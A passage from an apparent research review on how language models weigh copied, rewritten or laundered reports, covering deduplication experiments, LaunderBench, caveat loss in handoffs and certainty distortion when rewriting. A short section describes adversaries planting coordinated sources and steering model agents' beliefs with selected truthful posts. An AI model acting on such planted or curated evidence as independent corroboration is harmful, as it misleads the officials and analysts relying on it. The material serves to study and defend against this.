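Some models ignore information about where reports came from, so an agency could instead change which reports they see. Metales and colleagues simulated a month of incoming reports, with a model deciding which claims to accept. False claims arrived with ten copies each. The model saw either all the reports on a claim or only the earliest from each group of linked copies, up to ten reports.

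| Model | False claims accepted, all reports shown | False claims accepted, one report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% |

The models also accepted fewer true claims, with an average loss of at most 4.2 percentage points. Flash gained least because one report was usually enough for it to accept a claim.

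Simple counting rules did much worse than a model given cleaned evidence. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied falsehood and only a quarter of the true claims, half of which came from a single source. A rule that required two separate groups, like a newsroom's two-source rule, accepted 57% of the copied falsehoods. The software missed 8% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies in circulation there was a 57% chance that at least one would count as a second source. Anyone spreading a claim could raise that chance by sending more copies.

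Removing a copy can also remove useful information. The newspaper article in the dossier depends on the informant for its claim about rocket fuel, but it might name an official or give a date that no other report contains. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping reports that share an origin and giving each group one limited share of influence, while keeping the details that its members don't share. It also points out that software that splits documents or passes on syndicated text already determines how much weight each source gets, whether or not its designers intended this. The method assumes, however, that an earlier step has worked out which reports belong together.

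### Copies that the software cannot see

Metales and colleagues tested how well their software could find copies of an article after the text had been changed. They edited 200 articles the way client newspapers edit agency stories, removing the agency's credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The software still linked 92% of the edited versions to the originals. When phi4 reworded the same 200 articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number, the software linked none of them. It also linked none of the 200 rewrites by Llama 3.2 or the 200 by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

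A summary is also a rewrite, usually a shorter one. Suppose an analyst has a model condense Report 1 and files the result in the agency's archive. The next search about the plant may return both texts, and software of this kind will treat them as unrelated. The agency has now added an apparent source for the cousin's remark to its own archive. Each time the material passes through a model again, another can be added.

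The researchers tried a second test that compares content rather than wording. People who report an event independently usually bring in new names, places or figures, while a rewrite tends to repeat those in the original. Their software therefore checked the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later report against the earlier one, and flagged the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of them were new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of articles that two researchers had judged independent.

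This helped greatly when the software ran on 15,084 real articles into which the researchers had inserted claims. The table shows the share of false claims that phi4 accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group, with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reprints by other outlets | 57% | 9% |
| Rewrites by phi4 | 67% | 14% |
| Rewrites by phi4 with invented details added | 67% | 34% |
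| Two colluding sources that did not copy each other | 62% | 61% |

The figure for reprints overstates how well the method works, because the same software had identified those groups of reprints. Llama 3.2 showed a similar pattern, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, since repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

Human rewriting was much harder to catch than rewriting by a model. The content test flagged only 11 of 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source (17%), because journalists who rework an agency story or a press release usually add names and figures from elsewhere. The newspaper in the dossier would probably have added such details too. The test might also miss a model's summary of several reports, because it compares reports two at a time, and a summary that combines the cousin's claim with the new tanks would contain plenty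 that Report 1 does not. The test also compares names and numbers but not what the articles say about them, so it does not distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

Shared mistakes are another clue that one source copied another. *Data Fusion* (2015), a study of conflicting databases, calculates a probability of copying that rises as two sources agree on more items and disagree on fewer, and as more of the values they share are false. Shared true values are weak evidence of copying because accurate sources agree on them anyway. In one worked example, two independent sources, one right 97% of the time and the other 60%, would both be right about three items in a row roughly 20% of the time. Sharing the same error by accident is much less likely. If a report on the Niger deal had repeated the impossible date from the forged documents, the match would have pointed to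 a common origin. This approach is harder to use in intelligence work because someone has to know which details are false.

All these methods try to reconstruct a link that somebody once knew. When a model writes a summary, the software that runs it has the list of reports it supplied, and could easily save that list with the summary. A later search could then group the summary with its sources without comparing their text. The agency could also use the list to find which summaries to withdraw if Report 1 proved to be fabricated.

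### Why "count each source once" can make answers worse

When the origin of each report is recorded, an obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 problems they generated, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that made three reports apiece. The prompt gave the starting probability, the 65% reliability of each report, the dependence between reports from the same source, and the source of each report. A program could calculate the correct probability for every problem, so the researchers could measure how far off each model was.

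They tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each model answered once with the reports alone and once with an added instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The table gives the results as a typical error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's probability and the correct one.

| Model | Independent reports, no instruction | Independent reports, counting once | Effect of counting once when reports were pure copies |
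|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 1 point | 21 points | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 point | 21 points | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 points | 21 points | error fell from 18 points to 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 points | 25 points | no clear change |

Opus 5.5 and Sol were almost perfect at every level of dependence until they were told to count each source once. They followed that instruction exactly, and it made them wrong. Three reports from one source justify 86% confidence if their errors are independent, but counting the source once gives 65%. In real intelligence, three satellite passes on different days may appear under one source label, and counting that label once discards two good observations.

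Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies as 2.9 reports, so the instruction corrected a real mistake when dependence was high. When dependence was low, the instruction did more harm than good, and the change came somewhere between a dependence of 0.3 and 0.6. In a related test, two open-weight models over-counted three copies even more, with Qwen2.5-32B counting them as 3.4 reports and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5.

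Luna improved for a different reason. Its unaided answers often repeated the starting probability, as though it had read no reports. The instruction moved its answers somewhat closer to the correct ones, although they matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 problems with independent reports. An agency that checked only whether a model obeyed the rule would have ranked these models in the wrong order, with Opus 5.5 and Sol at the top and Luna at the bottom.

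A gentler note worked better as a general precaution. It told the models that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that they should avoid counting too much or too little. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but when the reports were pure copies, it helped Haiku 5.5 much less than strict counting did. Listing the reports under their sources, without any instruction, changed little on average.

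The benchmark gives the models a figure for how dependent the sources are, which no real dossier includes. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers withheld the figure and described dependence in words. Opus 5.5 and Sol then matched the exact answer in 319 and 435 of 998 problems, down from all 998. Their answers still reflected the degree of dependence fairly well. But an analyst who wants such a calculation has to supply a judgment about the sources' dependence that she may not have.

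### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some research finds that models are good at ignoring repetition. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families problems with proposed answers, which came from a tool such as a calculator or from a user. In one part of the study, nine models received two messages proposing the same answer to an arithmetic problem. A second message from a different channel had only 39% to 71% of the first one's effect, although two independent messages should count in full. When the software repeated the same tool message, the models largely discounted the repeat.

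This looks like the opposite of what happened to phi4 and Llama 3.2 in the news experiment, and of Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeating a record overturned models' preference for a government source.

The results differ partly because the models had different information about where the repeated claims came from. In the arithmetic test, the input showed the same tool returning the same output twice. In the news experiment, the copies carried the names of three outlets, and Llama 3.2 stopped accepting them when they all carried the same name. The models in the arithmetic test could also work out the answer themselves, while those in the news experiment could not look up an invented person.

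The strength of the model also matters. When told where the reports came from and which depended on others, Opus 5.5 and Sol gave a verbatim copy and a paraphrase the same weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed a note about origins but overreacted to it, while phi4 ignored one. Reasoning may explain some of this. Opus 5.5 and Sol ran with their built-in reasoning switched on, and Haiku 5.5 and Luna ran without it. Haiku 5.5 could still write out its working before answering, and when a later prompt told it not to, it matched the exact answer on 75 of 998 problems, down from 375. Even a strong model can't use a fact that is missing from the file, so the newest models, which nobody has tested on the news experiment, might still count three unlabelled paraphrases as three sources. A benchmark called LaunderBench addresses the separate question of whether a model can infer a hidden shared origin from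 matching details.

Even stating where a report came from can have side effects. In *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test cited by Shao and colleagues, models pooled reports that ranged from exact copies to model-written summaries. Statements about the sources slightly weakened the effect of documents that were not copies. A reader who should be 65% confident would fall short by one to three percentage points, which is small compared with the errors that copies caused in phi4.

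A model may also correctly identify two reports as having the same origin and still count them as separate evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test, using medical evidence, of whether models recognise reports of the same trial and, separately, whether they count such reports as independent corroboration. The paper notes that a model can reach the right verdict on a claim and still misstate how many studies support it. This error in a summary would mislead an official about how much would change if one source proved unreliable.

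Asking several models does not solve the problem either. A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Shao and colleagues, found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. If three models read the same dossier and all report that the plant makes rocket fuel, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the dossier itself.

### Planted and selected reports

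An adversary can also create copies deliberately by planting a claim with several outlets or informants, which others then repeat. If the planted sources coordinate without copying one another, comparing their texts will not expose them, as the colluding sources in the news experiment showed. Evidence from outside the reports, such as who owns an outlet or how an informant came forward, might expose them.

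An adversary can mislead a language model using only true statements. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models truthful posts about real news events, selected and arranged to suggest rumours that no single post established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five separate runs of a model voted, because every run had read the same posts.

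## Whether models trace reports to a shared origin and pass the finding on

When software has not grouped the copies in advance, the model has to notice them itself. In the dossier on the rocket fuel plant, it would have to recognise that the newspaper article goes back to the partner service's report, write a more cautious summary as a result, and tell the next reader why. Researchers tested these steps separately in 2026 and found that many models recognise a shared origin much better than they act on it.

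### One weak origin behind five pages

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *LaunderBench*, each with a question about an invented person, place or thing and five web pages that answer it. The pages all give the same answer, which comes from a single weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum, an unsourced wiki edit or satire mistaken for fact. Each page states which other page it cites, so a model does not have to infer hidden links.

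One scenario asks for the melting point of an invented alloy called Karneth bronze. Four pages that look like trade references give 924 °C and call the figure well established. All four cite only a fifth page, the blog of a hobbyist who melts scrap in his garage. He writes that he never got a clean thermometer reading and that the number is "just a hunch". GPT-4o-mini answered that the figure was well established because multiple sources document it.

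The citations in each scenario form one of three patterns. In about a third of the scenarios, every page cites the origin directly, as in the bronze example. In another third, the pages form a single chain, each citing the next. In the rest, two chains look separate but meet at the same origin, much like Reports 1 and 2 in the dossier. The single chain misled models most often. GPT-4.1, for example, called the claim established in 33 of 34 single chains but in only 7 of 33 scenarios where every page cited the origin directly.

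A model that cast doubt on every claim would score perfectly on these scenarios, so the researchers also wrote matched controls for 96 of them. Each control contains the same claim but supports it with at least two independent primary records. For the bronze, these include a laboratory measurement and an entry in an alloy registry.

The prompt asked each model to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the answer presented the claim as established, hedged it, traced it to a weak origin or left it out. Only the first counts as laundering. Five volunteers labelled 72 of the same answers, and the majority agreed with the judge on all 72 about whether the answer called the claim established. The measure is lenient in one respect, because a vague hedge passes even if the reader never learns about the hobbyist.

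The table gives the share of claims that each model called established. Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, so the table does not cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | One weak origin | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
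| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

Seven models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak claims, and five laundered at most 5% while accepting most of the sound claims used as controls. Sonnet accepted 79% of the controls, which understates how readily it accepts sound claims. Some of its refusals mentioned the pages' placeholder addresses, and with a plainer prompt it accepted 94 of the 96 controls.

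The six models that laundered most justified 79% of their laundered answers by saying that several sources agreed. They counted the pages but did not check where the pages got the figure. The same models did much better when one page included an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source. With that note, GPT-4o-mini called 4% of the claims established and no other model exceeded 1%. The prompt mattered here too, as GPT-4o-mini ignored the note in 28 of 100 scenarios when it was asked only for an answer, rather than also to assess the evidence.

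The laundering rates depend heavily on which model wrote the scenarios. Claude Opus drafted the main set and GPT-5.5 checked it, but both also took the test, so o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 more scenarios. The five OpenAI and Google models that had laundered most of the time or fairly often in the main set did so again, but their average rate fell from 67% to 31% and 39% on the two new sets. The five careful models laundered nothing in either new set. The two Qwen models' rates changed most, and Qwen2.5-32B laundered only 2 of the 30 scenarios that o3 wrote. The figures are therefore a better guide to which commercial models are careful than to how often an analyst would meet a laundered claim.

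### Changing only the citation links

A model could score well on these scenarios without following any citations, because the hobbyist admits that he is guessing. To test whether models do follow citations, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 new sets of five pages, all in the same neutral style and with no admissions of weakness. They made two versions of each set that differed only in what two of the pages cited. The citations all led back to one origin in one version and to two origins in the other. The table gives the number of claims, out of 100, that each model called established.

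| Model | One origin | Two origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98–100 | 98–100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively when the links changed. Sonnet and Haiku, which had laundered almost nothing in the main test, described more than half of the single-origin claims as established. Their caution in the main test must have come mostly from the wording of the origin page. Models like these would probably notice an informant who admits to guessing but could miss one who lies confidently, as Curveball did.

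The researchers also tried the reverse, rewriting the origin pages as personal notes whose writers admitted they were guessing. No model then called more than 4 of 100 claims established, whether the pages had one origin or two. So all twelve models can react to an explicit statement that a source is weak.

In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro called 18 claims established when they had one origin and 99 when they had two, so models from three companies can use the links. These results come from a single style of page and one answer per set. A model that called everything established may also have considered the links but set its standard too low for them to change its answer.

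### Recognising a shared origin without using it

Gemini 2.5 Flash often recognised that reports shared an origin without taking this into account when judging the claim. It correctly named and counted the origins in 84 of the 100 single-origin sets, yet called the claim established in 98 of the 100.

In a smaller experiment with 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini progressively more help. The model laundered 22 of the claims even when the prompt listed every citation between pages, 6 when it listed the origins, and none when it stated the type of source. An agency that stores the links between its reports would thus need to state plainly what those links show when using a model like this one.

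A list of links can even make a model worse at tracing reports. In another test, a witness's account passed from person to person for up to six steps. The models had to classify each person as having seen the event, heard about it from the witness, or heard about it from someone further down the chain. GPT-4o made no mistakes when given the chain in ordinary sentences, but it labeled 29 of 60 relayed reports first-hand when given the same chain as a list of who told whom. GPT-4.1 and Haiku, however, did better with the list.

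*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* extends the question to real documents. A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. Trial registration numbers usually show which papers share a trial, so the researchers could work out the right answers in advance.

One claim in the test was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The starting evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. GPT-5.5 was asked which of two further papers added independent evidence, and in all ten attempts it correctly chose a report of another trial, ARISE, over a later analysis of STRIVE. In five separate attempts, it read the main STRIVE report and the later analysis before assessing the claim, and each time it wrongly marked the later analysis as independent corroboration. It behaved the same way with papers on an asthma drug and a kidney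 treatment.

GPT-5.5 recognised exact repeats in this test, but it made mistakes when the second paper had its own title, wording and findings. Report 2 in the dossier presents the same difficulty.

GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when instructed to group the papers by trial before judging the evidence. In two further groups of trials, it miscounted in four of five attempts without the instruction and in none with it, and it still credited the independent trials. The much smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B miscounted every time, with or without the instruction.

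The evidence is limited because the first comparison covered only three claims and the repeated attempts used identical inputs. GPT-5.5 also recognised and judged in separate calls, so it could not see its earlier answer. Still, the result qualifies its excellent score on LaunderBench. On that benchmark it had to judge how well established a claim was, whereas in the medical test it had to judge independence and was not told to group papers by trial. GPT-5.5 may have interpreted "independent" loosely, since the later analysis did contain something new.

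Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap in how models use a source's record. In one of their invented cases, two sources disagree about which cabinet holds a binder. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, which cabinet the evidence favoured. They then swapped the records and checked whether the model changed its choice of cabinet.

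| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

The last two models could tell which source was better but almost entirely ignored this when they chose. Such a model could correctly copy an Admiralty reliability letter into a summary while giving it no weight in the conclusion.

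Zhang and colleagues also compared two messengers who passed on the same original record with two who each passed on a separate one. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, although past accuracy had little effect on that model, and shifted GPT-6 Sol's by 42 points. But in another part of the study, which also varied the sources' past accuracy, it shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. GPT-6 Sol seems to have followed the better track record there almost regardless of anything else. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that handles reliability well also handles shared origins well.

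The disputed cases have no correct answer, so a bigger change is not always better. Accuracy was measurable only when a trusted record was added to settle the matter, and then most of the models answered almost perfectly. In intelligence work, such a record often arrives too late to help.

Prompting can reduce the neglect. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Arranging those facts as a structured list made no further difference. Adding a general rule to consider reliability and not to treat reports from the same evidence as independent corroboration raised the effect to 64 points. The swap had little effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B under any of these conditions, though the rule did make that model more sensitive to shared origins.

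### What the next reader receives

In many systems, one model reads the documents and writes a briefing, and another answers questions from it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can hide doubt. The first model may have several plausible answers, but the next step needs a single one, so the first model passes that on with no indication of how close it came to choosing another. Readers of the memorandum on the Curveball meeting were in a similar position.

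Jiao and colleagues tested such handoffs with four OpenAI models. Each model read the pages of a weak-origin scenario, wrote a short briefing and then answered the question from the briefing alone. They also had each model label the type of source, and in a second version they attached that label to the briefing. In a third version, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both the briefing and the label. The table gives results out of 100 scenarios.

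| Model | Labelled the source as weak or circular | Called the claim established, own briefing | Same, with its own label attached | Same, with Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o correctly labeled 97 of the 100 claims as weakly supported, yet it called 76 of them established when it worked from its own prose. Attaching its labels cut this to 3. The two smaller models' own labels helped them less because many of those labels were wrong.

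Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgment gets lost in the handoff, but that is only partly right for GPT-4o, which had already laundered 72 claims in the main test, when it read the pages directly. GPT-4.1 did lose more after the handoff, going from 62 laundered claims to 78. For most of these models, the larger loss seems to come from writing ordinary prose, whether a briefing or an answer. The handoff makes that loss harder to repair because the next model no longer has the pages.

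### A record that travels with the claim

The label in this experiment is part of a "typed record", a small form with fixed fields for the value claimed, whether anyone has verified it, a short basis for the judgment and the type of source. For the type of source, the model must choose between independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting and "unknown".

With Opus's records, the four models labeled none of the weak claims established in 400 answers, and labeled the sound claims established in all 384 control answers. These perfect scores measure how well the models followed the records, because they had nothing else to judge by. GPT-5-mini filled in the records for the weak claims as successfully as Opus did.

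A fixed English sentence with the same contents gave the same results as the form, so the layout made no difference. A freely written warning was less dependable. When Opus was instructed to write a prose briefing explaining how the claim was grounded, the models again laundered nothing, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 sound claims. Opus had sometimes added doubts beyond the question of independence. The record's advantage is that the next model can't reword it.

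Models also rely on the record when it is wrong. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini fill in the form, and it wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak claims as resting on independent sources. The four models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers based on a wrong label, and in none of the 236 based on a correct one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's description of the exile group's defector as "considered reliable" was a wrong record of this kind.

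Access to the original reports may offer some protection. In the news experiment by Metales and colleagues, where models could see the reports, a false note about independence did not significantly raise acceptance. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they support giving the next reader a link to the reports as well as the record.

An agency also has to decide which model fills in the form. Jiao and colleagues tested 20, and nine labelled every weak and every sound scenario correctly. The nine included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both laundered about 30% of the weak claims in ordinary answers. Asking for the label seems to make some models do checking that they skip when they answer a question. Mistral-7B also labelled all 100 weak scenarios correctly, but it called almost everything weak and recognised only 1 of the 96 sound ones, which a test using only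 weak scenarios would have missed.

Other limits on a claim can disappear in a handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes models turning a requirement into a caveat or an optional check as they passed work along, even when the problem behind the requirement was still in the text. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), models passed on a private fact but dropped the marker that limited who could see it. Intelligence reports carry similar markers, such as a partner service's condition that nobody share its report with a third country. *Facts Without Rules* recommends separate fields for the permitted audience and for provenance, and says software should leave a field undecided if it has little confidence in the entry.

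### From test scenarios to intelligence files

Models can't already know the answer in tests with invented claims, but they may on real subjects, so Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases in which a false claim had spread from page to page, including a hoax about the inventor of the toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini called 12 of the 20 established and Claude Opus called one. With an added page explaining the error, GPT-4o-mini called one established and Claude Opus called none.

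For ten of these cases, the researchers instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still classified seven of the ten claims as established, apparently because it counted the edit as another source that agreed. Part of Opus's good result came from memorized debunkings of some of the stories, which would not be available for a secret report about a factory.

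The citations in LaunderBench are also much easier to follow than those in an intelligence archive. Every page names the page it relies on, and the origin is always in the set. LaunderBench also reports a small trial that removed the origin and left only the confident pages that repeated it. GPT-4o-mini laundered 23 of 30 claims in that trial, and Haiku laundered 5. When the origin was present with its caveat, they laundered 2 and 0. LaunderBench also tested a research program that plans its own searches, and it never retrieved the origin page in 120 runs. A search of an intelligence archive could miss the origin in the same way.

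Some links between reports do not appear in any text. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* proves that software can always recover the right grouping from the text alone only if identical text always implies the same grouping. Intelligence reports do not meet that condition. The partner service's report could have the same wording whether it came from the informant behind Report 1 or from a neighbour who noticed the same thing independently.

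Guessing whether reports share an origin is risky because a wrong guess can mean counting evidence twice or discarding it, as *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) explains. The experiments in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* give a sense of how large these errors can be in four small models from the Qwen3, Phi-4 and Mistral families. Presenting one source's text as four records instead of one raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record, without changing the words, lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

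In medicine, each trial gets a number that appears on its papers, so readers can tell when several papers report the same trial. Intelligence services hide their sources' identities, but a service that runs an informant knows which reports are his. It could mark them all with an arbitrary code that reveals only that they share a source, and a model or an analyst could then group them without learning his name. This would not connect Reports 1 and 2, because the informant spoke to two services and each would give him its own code. The services would have to compare their lists, and they might refuse for fear of leaks.

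Each handoff in LaunderBench also carries a single claim, whereas an intelligence assessment may contain dozens, each with its own sources. Jiao and colleagues did not test whether models keep each record attached to the right claim. Separate records would also fail to show when one judgment rests on another. In the case of Iraq, a record for the judgment about chemical weapons would have listed satellite images of trucks but not Curveball.

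The form also lacks a label that intelligence work often needs, for one good source whose report several others repeat, such as a well-placed official whose account reaches an agency through three partner services. Jiao and colleagues therefore added a field for the number of independent sources. When they mixed one sound record in with copies of a weak claim, each of the 13 models they tested found the sound record in at least 25 of 30 scenarios. Some models did worse when every page went back to the weak origin and the right count was zero. GPT-4o-mini gave that count in only 3 of 30 scenarios, usually because it counted the origin or one of its copies as an independent source.

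For the rocket fuel plant, even that field would need to accept a range. The record should give the number of independent sources as one or two, note that Report 3 repeats Report 2, and state that nobody has established whether Reports 1 and 2 come from the same man. It should also give the basis for the claim, which is an untested informant quoting his cousin. Only the partner service could help narrow the range to a single number, so the analyst would have to ask it.

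## How caveats are dropped or strengthened in rewriting

A summary can count its sources correctly and still launder weak ones by stating their claims too confidently. The record for the rocket fuel plant might list one untested informant, but if the sentence above it is "The plant makes rocket fuel", a hurried official may read only that sentence. Models write such sentences by rephrasing their sources, which often changes how sure a claim sounds.

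### Five kinds of caveat

Suppose the analyst has turned the four reports in the invented dossier into a short assessment, and a model rewrites it for a daily bulletin. Each row of the table shows one kind of caveat and what a careless rewrite might do to it.

| Kind of caveat | In the assessment | In the bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The cousin says the plant "may" make rocket fuel | The cousin says the plant makes rocket fuel |
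| Probability word | The plant is "unlikely" to make rocket fuel | There is "little chance" that the plant makes rocket fuel |
| Confidence level | "We have low confidence in this judgment" | Nothing |
| Scope limit | The cousin described one workshop last spring | The cousin described the plant |
| Warning about the source | An informant whose record nobody can judge (F3) | An informant |

The phrases "we judge" and "we assess" are hedges. Kantor and colleagues reproduce a US intelligence note explaining that such phrases convey an assessment and do not imply proof. Editors cut these phrases from the 2002 white paper on Iraq as a matter of style.

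A language model can easily move a judgment out of its official probability range by replacing one everyday phrase with another, because ordinary synonyms do not match the official scale. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces figures for what people take such words to mean, with a median of 20% for "unlikely" and 10% for both "little chance" and "improbable". On ODNI's scale, "unlikely" and "improbable" both mean 20% to 45%.

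Dropping a confidence level can make a reassuring judgment too strong. An official who reads only that a plant is unlikely to make rocket fuel may stop worrying about it, even though the analyst had almost no evidence.

An informant did report the claim and the cousin did describe the plant, so the bulletin's versions of the scope limit and the source warning are still true. An editor who checks each sentence for errors will find none.

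### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion, the share of rewritten texts that sound more or less certain than the originals. They gave GPT-5.4 mini each original and its rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They then asked again with the order swapped, and counted a tie if the model picked a different text the second time.

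To check this judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant's answers. The figures below are therefore a fair guide to what the average reader would notice, but individual readers differ a lot.

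Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence research findings, either as a paraphrase or as a sentence for the New York Times. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, either as a paraphrase or in plain language for a patient. Half of these 800 sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
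|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

These rates include slight changes. When the researchers counted only pairs the judge called clearly different, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4% and 16%. An older classifier trained on human ratings also gave lower rates of 25% to 36% for paraphrased science and 6% to 13% for paraphrased X-ray sentences. So models distort certainty in up to 75% of cases only if slight changes in tone count as distortion.

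The direction of the changes matters more for laundering. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the science tasks, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray tasks, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, while nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it.

The research findings that sounded least certain gained the most certainty in rewriting. Every model except nano made 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter sound more certain. The models toned down only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that already sounded confident.

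### Rewriting the rewrite

An assessment may pass from an analyst's notes to a branch summary and then to a daily brief. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until it had made five versions.

Most of the distortion in the research findings came in the first rewrite, but the X-ray sentences kept sounding more certain as they were paraphrased again. After one paraphrase, 20% of Haiku's sentences sounded more certain than the originals, and after five, 40% did. The share that sounded less certain barely changed in any model.

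In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". An editor who compared each version only with the one before might accept every change. The claim about Iraqi biological weapons also grew stronger over two years of human drafting, from "suggests" to "has".

Hedging words were about three times as common in the X-ray reports as in the research findings, at 4.8 per 100 words against 1.5. The models therefore had more hedges to remove from the X-ray reports, though the researchers did not test whether this explains the difference in results. Intelligence assessments also contain many hedges, so models may treat them more like the X-ray reports.

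Software that condenses its own notes can also drop caveats in a single step. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two products that consolidate what an AI assistant has learned into a long-term memory. Both turned a tentative remark about a colleague's access rights into a fact every time, while a memory store that kept the exact words never did.

### Larger models and whole documents

Larger models from the same companies did somewhat better, but not consistently. The table covers the task with the highest distortion in each field.

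| Model | News: certainty changed | News: more certain | X-ray paraphrase: certainty changed | X-ray paraphrase: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 23% | 26% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 40% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 29% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 40% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
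| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of news sentences as often as the small nano model, but about two-thirds of its changes made the claim weaker. Weakening a claim is a fault in a summary, but it doesn't make a weak source look stronger. GPT-5.4 mini's good scores may be biased because it was also the judge, but the older classifier ranked the three GPT models in the same order. Belem and colleagues ran the tests between March and May 2026, before the release of current models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

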